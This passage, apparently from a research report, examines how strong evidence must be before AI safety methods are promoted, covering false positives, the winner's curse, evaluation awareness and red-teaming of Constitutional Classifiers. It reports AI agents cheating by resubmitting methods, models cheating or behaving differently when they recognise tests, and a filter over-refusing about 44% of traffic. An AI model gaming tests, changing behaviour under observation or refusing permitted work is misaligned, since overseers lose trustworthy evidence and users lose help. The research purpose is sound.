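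The gates in *CONFIRM* also held back many claims that were probably true. The system withheld 59% of a set of claims that the published literature supports, and 89% of a set that the literature does not support. Strict gates for safety methods would presumably also delay some useful methods while their inventors collected more data. Stage 3 of Navaie's plan would be the first chance to see whether high ECAISA scores correlate with successful replication.

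## How strong must a result be before a method is promoted?

A small calculation shows what a team gets in return for the useful methods that strict gates hold back.

Suppose a safety team screens 100 candidate methods, of which 10 work. The test has 80% power, so each working method has an 80% chance of passing. It also has a 5% false-positive rate, so each of the 90 useless methods has a 5% chance of passing. On average, 8 working methods and 4.5 useless ones pass. Only 64% of the promoted methods work, although many people would expect 95% from a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

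The team then gives the survivors a second test with the same power and false-positive rate.

| Stage | Working methods | Useless methods | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| After the first test | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| After a second, independent test | 6.4 | 0.225 | 97% |
| After a second test that shares a flaw with the first | 6.4 | 2.36 | 73% |

The second independent test removes nearly all the useless methods, but the two tests together also lose 3.6 of the 10 that work. The general rule is

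odds after a pass = odds before × power ÷ false-positive rate

Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16, so they rise from 1 to 9 before testing to 16 to 9 after the first test and 256 to 9 after the second.

*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) makes the first-stage calculation for 1,000 experiments and concludes that scientists who rely on the 5% threshold will often mistake false positives for real effects. The result depends heavily on the share of candidates that work. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* points out that if 55% of scientists' hypotheses are right, only 5% of their positive results are false. Drug developers can estimate the share of candidates that work from trial records, but safety researchers mostly have to guess.

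The assumed power of 80% may also be too high. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests. If a safety method halves a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a comparison on this set has only a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement. With that power, the first test would pass 2.3 working methods and 4.5 useless ones, so about two-thirds of the promoted methods would be useless.

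Colquhoun would prefer a threshold of 0.1% and treats a result near 5% as "worth another look", which is a fair description of a screening result. One test at the 0.1% level with 80% power would pass, on average, 8 working methods and 0.09 useless ones. However, it would need about 2.2 times as much data on each of the 100 candidates, while the two-stage plan repeats the original test on only 12 or 13. The two-stage plan therefore needs less data overall, but it loses more working methods.

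### When both tests share a flaw

The 97% figure holds only if a useless method that passed the first test by chance is no more likely than any other useless method to pass the second. Suppose both tests use the same AI model as a judge, and that this judge wrongly scores polite, evasive answers as safe. If half of the 4.5 false positives passed because of this error, those 2.25 methods will pass the second test too. The other 2.25 each have a 5% chance of passing, which adds 0.11. About 2.4 useless methods survive, and the share of surviving methods that work falls to 73%.

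A third test with the same judge would lower the share slightly, to 69%. It would reject another fifth of the working methods, leaving 5.1, but none of the methods that exploit the judge. If the third test used a judge without this flaw, the share would rise to about 98%. So the independence of the rungs matters as much as their number. This is a practical concern, since at least one published safety gain has depended on the choice of judge.

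Before a team counts how many rungs a method has passed, it can check for shared flaws by listing what the tests have in common, such as the judge, the source of the prompts, the base model and the people who wrote the code. If every test shares one of these, the tests can't show whether the result depends on it.

### Why the best result is usually too high

Even when a promoted method works, its measured effect is probably too large. Colquhoun simulated experiments on a treatment with a true effect of 1 and looked only at those that passed the 5% significance threshold. The average effect among them was 1.14 with 78% power, about 1.4 with 46% power, and about 1.8 with 22% power. In a small experiment, an accurate estimate is often too small to pass, so most results that do pass are overestimates.

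Picking the best of several candidates causes a similar error, known as the winner's curse. Suppose a team builds 16 filters that each block exactly 80% of attacks, and tests each one on a different random set of 100 attacks. Each score has a standard error of 4 points. On average, the highest of the 16 scores is about 1.77 standard errors too high, so the winning filter appears to block about 87% of attacks.

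If the filters really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected overstatement on new test data as

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ depends on the number of candidates (1.03 for 4 and 1.77 for 16). If the filters' true blocking rates also had a standard deviation of 4 points, *h*² would be 0.5 and σ would be 5.7. The winner would score about 10 points above the average filter, and half of that lead would be luck.

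In a preregistered experiment, Hu and Tang had AI models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. The final score on the items used for selection was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on new items when there were 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256.

The best score among many candidates is biased upwards, and safety researchers will face this bias more often as they automate the search for methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. They compared the agents' best methods with human researchers' ideas, but acknowledged that the winners' scores had this bias because each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

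Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method in writing before it saw any result, and did not let it change the description afterwards. For each problem, they hid one benchmark from the agents. They used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they kept a separate audit with simulated conversations for the final test. They also excluded the 2.4% of agent runs in which they detected cheating. Some of the cheating agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A useless method with a 5% chance of passing each try has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.95^10).

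Preregistration limits selection because a team that has committed to one analysis can't run five and report the best one. Held-out data weren't used to choose the winning method, so any luck that helped it win doesn't inflate its score on them. Neither precaution corrects for a faulty judge, because the same mistakes will recur in a preregistered test.

A held-out test can reduce the bias in a reported gain without helping the team find a better method. Hu and Tang could remove the average bias by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 untouched items, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also tried a rule that chose a candidate on half the selection items and accepted it only if it also did better on the other half. Over whole runs, this rule did no better than accepting every apparent improvement. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports a similar result for language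 model leaderboards, where correcting the winner's score reduces the inflation but leaves nearly tied models hard to rank.

How a team uses the held-out data also matters. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines studies that use a statistical model both to choose a policy and to predict how well it would work. Fitting a second model on separate data does not rule out false gains unless the models meet strict conditions. A safety team could report false gains in the same way if it predicts how much harm a method would prevent instead of observing it.

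### PEAR's promotion rule

PEAR is an industrial system for testing changes to the search engine of an online shop. It was not designed for safety research, but its promotion rule is unusually exact. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, describe four levels:

1. Offline replay: a scoring model rates the results that the changed search engine would have given for old searches.
2. Shadow traffic: the same scoring model rates results for copies of live searches, which users never see.
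3. Rapid online evaluation: a small random group of users gets the new results for a matter of hours.
4. Decision-grade online evaluation: a larger random group gets them for days.

At each level, PEAR records the estimated effect compared with the existing search engine, a confidence interval and a decision. The interval is

estimated effect ± *t* × standard error

where *t* is about 1.96 for a 95% interval and a large sample. PEAR promotes the change if the whole interval is above zero, retains it for more testing if the interval includes zero, and stops it if the whole interval is below zero. For example, an estimated gain of 2% with a standard error of 0.8% gives an interval from 0.4% to 3.6%, and the change moves up. With a standard error of 1.5%, the interval runs from −0.9% to 4.9%, and the change stays where it is. A person must also approve any change before users see it.

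The published experiments skipped the first level because of restrictions on data access and began with shadow traffic. Across three tasks, Wang and colleagues ran 454 experimental groups at that level and promoted 13 candidates. If every group had tested a change with no effect, about 11 would have passed by chance, because such a change has a 2.5% chance of producing a confidence interval wholly above zero. The comparison is rough, since some groups may have been baselines or repeats, and harmful changes would pass less often. Still, readers need to know how many tests a team ran to judge its list of promoted candidates.

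The later levels were more informative. In one task, eight candidates passed the shadow-traffic level, but only one showed a significant gain at the final level, where it increased orders per daily user by 3.3%. In another task, the best change increased orders per daily user by 2.7%. Wang and colleagues traced that change and a second candidate through all three levels.

| Candidate | Shadow traffic (predicted orders) | Rapid online (observed orders) | Decision-grade (orders per daily user) |
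|---|---|---|---|
| A | +45.9% | +15.5% | +2.7% |
| B | +61.6% | +29.8% | +2.2% |

Both effects stayed positive, but the early figures were very poor predictors of the final ones, and the candidate that led at the first two levels finished second. The levels used different measures and periods, so Wang and colleagues compare only the direction of the effects. The winner's curse could explain part of the decline, but the data are not sufficient to determine how much.

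Safety researchers would need to change the rule, which sets no limit on how often a team may retest a retained candidate. If each retest uses new data, a change with no effect has a 2.5% chance of being promoted and a 2.5% chance of being stopped each time, so with unlimited retests it has a 50% chance of eventually being promoted. A safety ladder should fix the number of attempts in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated testing. It should also require the whole interval to be above the smallest useful improvement, because a filter that blocks only 0.1% more attacks is probably not worth promoting, however certain that improvement is. PEAR's first two levels use the same scoring model, so passing both would be weaker evidence than passing two independent tests.

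### What a run without failures shows

PEAR measures average gains, but a safety claim often concerns failures so rare that a test may contain none. Suppose a filter faces *n* independent attacks, each with the same probability *p* of getting through. The chance that it stops them all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect result is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

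This is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which Kaur uses in its exact form. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 attacks without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%. To claim less than one failure in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 attacks without a failure.

The bound is only as good as its assumptions. If the team fixes the filter after each failure and reruns the same 300 attacks until none succeeds, the final zero says very little about new attacks. The attacks must also be independent, and benchmark prompts often are not, because their writers produce many versions of the same template. Kaur estimates the effective number of trials as

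*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 30 templates, ten prompts from each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attacks are worth about 158. The upper bound then rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends a model of the correlation for a formal analysis.

Developers don't always publish enough data for readers to make even this adjustment. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave harmful responses to 4 of 328 test prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Because the 4 is a count of prompts, readers can't calculate the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which would be closer to what users experience.

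### Kaur's evidential ceiling

A bound on the failure rate still does not show how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result could change the odds that a system is unsafe, given a fixed testing budget. For evidence of safety from a fixed set of prompts, the best possible result is no failures at all. Its effect is

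Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

where *p*ᵤ is the failure rate of an unsafe system, *p*ₛ is the rate of an acceptable one, and *n* is the number of independent prompts. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by Λ, so a value near 1 means that the result is almost worthless. Kaur also expresses the ceiling in bits, as the size of log₂ Λ.

Suppose that an unsafe filter fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, an acceptable one fails on 1 in 2,000, and the filter being tested has no failures on the 520 AdvBench prompts. The likelihood ratio Λ is then (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77, which lowers a 50% prior probability that the filter is unsafe to 44%. If the failure rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would give a Λ of 0.07 and lower the probability to about 7%. The benchmark is therefore much more informative about common failures than about rare ones, for which it is nearly useless.

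Kaur calculates how many prompts a clean result would need to support various claims. Each column gives an unsafe failure rate, and the acceptable rate is always half of it.

| What a clean result achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leaves an unsafe system less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
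| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Even 100,000 prompts could not halve the odds if the unsafe rate were below about 1 in 72,000. For rarer failures, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and find other kinds of evidence.

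The formula also sets the gate according to the stakes, as ECAISA tries to do with tiers. If releasing an unsafe system is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the initial odds that it is unsafe are *O*, Λ must be at most 1/(*L* × *O*). With *L* = 100 and even odds, this is 0.01, the hundredfold cut in the bottom row. A team that can estimate *L* and *O* can therefore work out the size of the test before running it, although people will disagree about both values.

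The ceiling depends on which two systems the team compares. Failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 are hard to tell apart, which partly explains the 0.77. If the acceptable system never failed, Λ would be 0.59, still a modest change. Kaur also assumes the failure rates instead of measuring them and notes that the mathematics is elementary. The broad difference between common and rare failures is more reliable than any number in the table.

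What a single failure implies also depends on the failure rates being compared. In the example with rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the unsafe system should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the acceptable one two or three times, so exactly one failure is evidence that the system is acceptable. With rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, exactly one failure in the same number of prompts raises the odds that the system is unsafe by about 54%. A rule that rejects a method after any failure therefore suits rare, severe harms better than common, mild ones.

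If a ladder consists only of passive benchmarks, whose prompts are fixed in advance, adding more of them doesn't get around the ceiling. For the failure rates behind the 0.77, clean results on ten independent benchmarks the size of AdvBench would provide about as much evidence as a clean result on one provides about the more common failures. Real benchmarks are also unlikely to be fully independent. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench, another popular set, cover a narrow and partly overlapping range of prompts. Clean scores on both might justify promotion for a claim about common failures on similar prompts, but not for a claim about catastrophic failures.

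An adaptive test can provide much more evidence per trial. Suppose a team of attackers would break an unsafe filter 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If they fail, Λ is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts in the 1-in-1,000 case. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. If the attackers would break either filter equally often, their failure provides no evidence, however high their usual success rate. A hundred attempts by one expert who learns from each reply count as one trial.

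To use this reasoning at a gate, the team must know how often the attackers succeed against an unsafe system. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the attackers target a system with a known weakness. For a deception probe, this could be a model that researchers have trained to lie. The team also needs at least an upper limit on how often the attackers would break an acceptable system, which is harder to measure. The control can mislead if the real model recognises that it is being tested and the control model does not. In that case, the attackers' failure is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

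## What counts as external validation of a safety method?

A positive control can show that a test is able to expose a bad method, but the test still covers only one setting. In external validation, researchers keep the finished method fixed and change the setting. They can change the model, the judge that scores the answers, the users, the research team or the scaffold (the software around a model, such as its standing instructions, tools and any other models that check its work). They can also bring in an opponent who knows the method.

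| What changes | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The result does not depend on one judge's habits | Whether both judges make the same mistake |
| Model | The recipe works on more than the model its inventors used | Whether it will work on the next, more capable model |
| Scaffold | The effect survives other instructions, tools and question formats | How it holds up in other products and in long tasks |
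| Users | People get the benefit when they use the method themselves | How other groups would use it, and whether habits change over time |
| Research team | Outsiders can get the result without the inventors' help | Flaws in any data, code or judge that both teams used |
| Opponent | These attackers failed with the time and access they had | What better attackers may find later |

When the team tests the hypothetical deception probe on a second model, only the procedure for building the probe can stay fixed, including the rules for picking the layer and setting the threshold. If the team adjusts that procedure until it works on the second model, that model has become part of development, and the team needs a third model for the external test.

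### A different judge

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt meant to stop AI models from giving confident medical answers without enough information. The prompt tells the model to list the evidence it has and the evidence it lacks, decide whether it has enough, and avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment if the evidence is insufficient. Four models each answered 300 questions with this prompt and with an ordinary one, giving 1,200 pairs of answers. The main judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5.4-nano, labelled 592 of the ordinary answers and 296 of the answers to the new prompt as unsafely overconfident, a reduction of 24.7 percentage points (95% interval 21.8 to 27.7).

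Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then scored the same answers by the same written criteria, and its scores gave a reduction of 13.1 points. This is far outside the main judge's interval, which accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for the choice of judge. Of the 3,534 answers that both models scored, the main judge alone rated 1,147 unsafe, and Sonnet alone rated 15 unsafe.

Three doctors also rated samples of the answers without knowing the model, the prompt or the judges' verdicts. In a sample of 120, a majority of the doctors rated 6.7% of the answers unsafe, while the main judge had flagged 44%. The doctors agreed with only about 15% of the main judge's unsafe labels. A second sample included many answers that the main judge had called unsafe and Sonnet had called safe. Afrasyab excluded one doctor's ratings of this sample as unreliable, and the other two agreed with Sonnet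 on all 46 disputed answers that they could judge.

If the doctors had upheld 15% of the labels under both prompts, the rate of unsafe answers would have fallen from about 7.4% to 3.7%, a halving but a gain of less than four percentage points. This calculation is only illustrative, because the doctors found very few unsafe answers and Afrasyab warns against applying the 15% to the whole study. Afrasyab reports that the findings from Sonnet and the doctors both supported the direction of the effect, but its size remains uncertain. The prompt could therefore pass a gate that requires only evidence of improvement, but it should not pass one that requires a 20-point gain.

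The prompt also made models use headings such as "evidence missing", and a judge might reward the headings alone. To check this, Afrasyab kept the headings but told the models to commit to a firm answer. On a smaller set of questions, the main judge flagged 79.8% of these answers, compared with 22.9% for the original prompt, so it was evidently reacting to more than the headings.

The safety score counted a refusal to diagnose as safe even when the model had all the information it needed, so it did not capture the loss of correct diagnoses. In 330 such cases, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5 lost 2 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 7, but Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 75% to 17%. The exact losses are provisional because another AI judge scored these diagnoses and no doctor checked them. Still, the same prompt could reasonably pass for GPT-5.5 and fail for Gemini.

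### Different models and scaffolds

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the scaffold and *C* is the context, which includes the users, their tasks and any human oversight. They imagine two medical tools with identical weights. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about medications and allergies first. No test of the weights alone could tell the two tools apart, although one may be much safer.

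Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered the same 15 questions under four sets of instructions, to test how much the scaffold matters. The first set was plain. The other three told the model to ask for missing details, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and explain how to check the answer. Two outside coders, who did not know which instructions the model had received, scored the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 on how well each answer helped the user verify it.

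On the 12 questions that left out important details, Claude's average rose from 0.42 under the plain instructions to a perfect 2.00 under the instructions about checking. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under both. Llama's average fell from 1.25 to 0.50, although its differences across the four scaffolds were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.063). A team that had tested the checking instructions only on Claude would not have known that they might do nothing for another model.

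Each average in the study comes from only 12 answers, so the study shows that scaffolds can interact with models better than it measures how often they do. The scaffolds were only different instructions, tested without a real product or users. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that evidence from one level, such as fixed questions, gives only an upper bound on how well a deployed system would behave. Their own results contradict this, because Claude did far better with the right scaffold than without one, which means a simple test can give a result that is too low as well as too high.

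*Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a much larger experiment, in which David Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks for social bias, common falsehoods, sycophancy, and refusing too much or too little. Gringras compared direct questions with three scaffolds and analysed 60,112 scored answers. In one scaffold, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first copy could revise it. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave the parts to separate copies of the model and combined their replies.

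Gringras decided in advance to count a change of less than 2 points in either direction as equivalent. The test required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within that range. This is a stricter standard than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because a study has too little data. The tool scaffold and the critic each lowered the average score by 0.8 points and passed. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points and failed.

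The averages hid large differences between models. The critic, itself a simple safety method, raised Llama 4's overall score by 3.8 points but lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 by 3.9. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. An average near zero can therefore mean that a change made no difference, or that it helped some models and harmed others.

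Much of the map-reduce effect may have come from the question format. Most questions were multiple choice, and splitting them up usually removed the answer options from the parts given to the separate copies. In a follow-up, Gringras asked five models matching questions with and without options.

| Benchmark | Score with options | Score without options |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
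| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Common falsehoods | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the others, so the gaps reflect the whole testing procedure and not necessarily a change in the models' behaviour. If the original test of a method against sycophancy used multiple choice and an outside team tried to replicate the result with open questions, the scores could rise by 20 points even if the method did nothing. The outside team therefore also has to test the model without the method in the new format.

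Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was one of the six models in the study. Excluding Opus from the results reduced the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points, but the effect remained clear. Gringras lists the departures from the registered plan, such as an extra model and an accidental limit on answer length, and calls for an independent team to replicate the study with software built using a different model.

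### A trial with real users

None of these studies measured what people do with a safety method. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, set out how to run trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of people without it. They organise 33 guidelines under five principles. Two of these are internal and external validity, and the other three are:

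- Construct validity: whether the outcome captures what the researchers care about, such as skill at diagnosis and not just speed.
- Statistical conclusion validity: whether the data are strong enough for the claim.
- Transparency, repeatability and verification: whether others can see what the researchers did, check it and repeat it.

To test a safeguard, researchers would have to change the comparison so that both groups use the same AI system and only one has the safeguard. For example, a company that employs people to review Model A's conversations could plant some known lies among those conversations and randomly choose which reviewers see the deception probe's flags.

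Under the guidelines, the company would write down before the trial how the probe is supposed to help: the probe flags a lie, and a reviewer notices the flag, checks the answer and stops it from causing harm. The company should also list the ways this could fail, such as reviewers starting to ignore flags after too many false alarms. It should then choose one main outcome, such as the share of planted lies that reviewers stop, and say whether the results are meant to apply to experienced reviewers or new ones.

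During the trial, reviewers without flags should have the same screen layout as those with flags, so that the company does not mistake an effect of the layout for an effect of the probe. The company should log who uses the flags, but its main analysis should compare the groups as originally assigned, because any tendency to ignore the flags is part of the method's real effect. The company cannot blind the reviewers, since they will know whether they can see flags, but it can blind the people who grade their decisions.

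The guideline on harms matters particularly for a detector because reviewers who trust the probe may stop looking closely at answers it has not flagged. The company should therefore compare how often the two groups catch lies that the probe misses. If the group with flags does much worse on these, the probe could be making the most evasive lies less likely to be caught, even if it raises the total number caught.

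Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims, and suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better estimate. For 80% power with two equal groups, the number of people per group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (2.81 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. This gives about 170 to 300 people in each group, more reviewers than many companies have. The company could randomise conversations instead, so that every reviewer sees flags on some and not others. But reviewers might then learn from the flags what to look for and use this knowledge on the rest, which would make the probe seem less useful than it is.

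Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. If a safeguard succeeded in a trial like those used for drugs, the result would offer little evidence that it works against people who deliberately try to get around it.

### Outside teams and opponents

The same paper cites large replication projects in the social and behavioural sciences. About half the published claims held up when other researchers collected new data, and the new effects were typically less than half the original size. When other analysts reanalysed the original data in their own way, 74% reached the same broad conclusion, but only 34% got a closely matching estimate.

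Kelly and colleagues distinguish rerunning the same analysis on the same data, trying a different analysis on the same data, and repeating the study with new data. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others, so they advise against treating the three as rungs of one ladder. Rerunning the inventors' code, for example, may expose a programming error but not a faulty judge, so a gate that requires "independent replication" should specify which kind.

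Developers can get outside evidence by testing each other's systems. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. The exercise evaluated whole models, so it could not show which safety method produced a good score. To validate a particular method developed by one company, the other would have to apply it to its own model and compare the result with the same model without it.

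An outside team may still choose easy conditions by accident. An attacker looks for the conditions in which the method is weakest, such as a particular model, scaffold or type of request. Withstanding a strong attacker can therefore count for more than passing tests under several new but ordinary conditions. But if the attacker knew nothing about it, the method may have survived only because it was secret, and that protection could disappear once someone publishes a description.

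### When a model recognises the test

The hardest objection to all this evidence is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A new judge, team or scaffold does not solve this if the model can still detect that the situation is artificial.

In one of Kaur's examples, an unsafe system fails on 1 prompt in 100 and an acceptable one on 1 in 200, so a clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence of safety. But if the unsafe system recognises half of the prompts as tests and never fails on those, its failure rate in the test falls to 1 in 200, the same as the acceptable system's, and a clean result provides no evidence either way.

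A safety method can also appear to work because it makes the model recognise tests more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it does not recognise and 1% of those it does. If a training procedure raises recognition from 20% to 60% of tests and changes nothing else, measured misbehaviour falls from 8.2% to 4.6% with no benefit to users. Test recognition probably explains part of the improvement in one study of training against scheming. This is less of a concern for a simple filter that classifies text, because it cannot recognise tests, although its test inputs may still be unrealistic.

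There is some direct evidence that a model can behave better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

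But models can also behave worse in tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether models can detect tests, notes that a model may misbehave because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Every model did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

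The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. They respected the warning in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed the purpose correctly, and in 22.8% of those in which they guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the task. Hsu and Arnesen did not randomly assign these guesses, so the attempts may have differed in other ways. Even so, the result shows why nobody can correct a test score simply by assuming that models behave better under observation.

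Other researchers find smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did when they didn't say so. The size of the effect probably depends on the model and the task.

### What realism, deployment data and tests of awareness can add

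An obvious response is to make tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal transcripts, with realistic software around them. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how an environment that seemed real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, because better models detect small inconsistencies in a tool's replies or obstacles that seem too convenient. A team that validated a method on last year's scenarios may therefore need new ones even if the method has not changed.

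Deployment data avoid much of this problem because the tasks are real, but a company has no such data for a method it has not yet released. As with a canary release, rare or hidden failures may also not show up in the data. Matching real cases to test cases is inexact too, as Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge. In their comparison, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. With only six models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a test can be useful for ranking models even if its absolute scores are wrong.

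Researchers can also measure a model's awareness of being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) argue in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that current models still offer a chance to study it directly. The simplest approach is to count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, separates the question of whether a model detects a test from whether detection changes its safety behaviour.

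Anthropic's reporting shows why both are necessary. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that an internal analysis found signs of evaluation awareness shaping a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, so readers know that the audit is less reliable but not which way to adjust its results.

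A more direct test is to suppress the model's internal signal of being in a test and see how its behaviour changes. Ivanov's *igor ivanov s shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes an Anthropic system card describing such an experiment. Suppressing one signal moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. This is good evidence that the model's recognition of the test was hiding some bad behaviour. But this kind of test requires access to the model's internals, and a commenter in the thread doubts that the experiment captured all of the model's unexpressed awareness of being tested.

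For a safety method, the most useful version of these experiments would test the model with and without the method, each with and without the signal suppressed. If the benefit disappeared when the signal was suppressed, the team should suspect that the method had mostly taught the model to recognise tests. If the benefit remained, that would be encouraging, though suppression may leave some awareness in place or disturb other behaviour. Anthropic plans to keep making separate arguments for safety that do not all rely on behaviour in tests.

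An external evaluator should sometimes decline to give a grade. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was in a test. The tests had produced results, but the evaluator could not tell how the model would behave outside them. That uncertainty is a reason to hold a method at its current stage.

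## How have real safety techniques fared as the tests got harder?

The records of four recent methods give some idea of how often the next test changes the assessment of a method, and so of whether it is overcautious to hold back one whose results so far are all good. Attackers got past Anthropic's jailbreak filters after thousands of hours of trying. Simple probes outperformed sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate tool. Training against scheming produced a large improvement that is hard to interpret. Training methods invented by AI agents have done well in nearly every test, but only their developers have run those tests.

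### Constitutional Classifiers

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has tried to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons. They reason that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of making such a weapon. For example, someone with a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). But that calculation assumes the steps are independent, and a universal jailbreak would work on nearly all of them.

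Sharma and colleagues' defence runs two classifiers alongside the model. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. They trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

They first built a prototype and paid outsiders to attack it. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants tried to find a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that met this standard, and only nine described one that got answers to more than six questions. One report appeared to meet the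 standard, but this was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which had let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier flagged a problem.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter can be very robust if it blocks nearly half of all traffic, so the red-teaming result meant little for a real product until the refusal rate came down.

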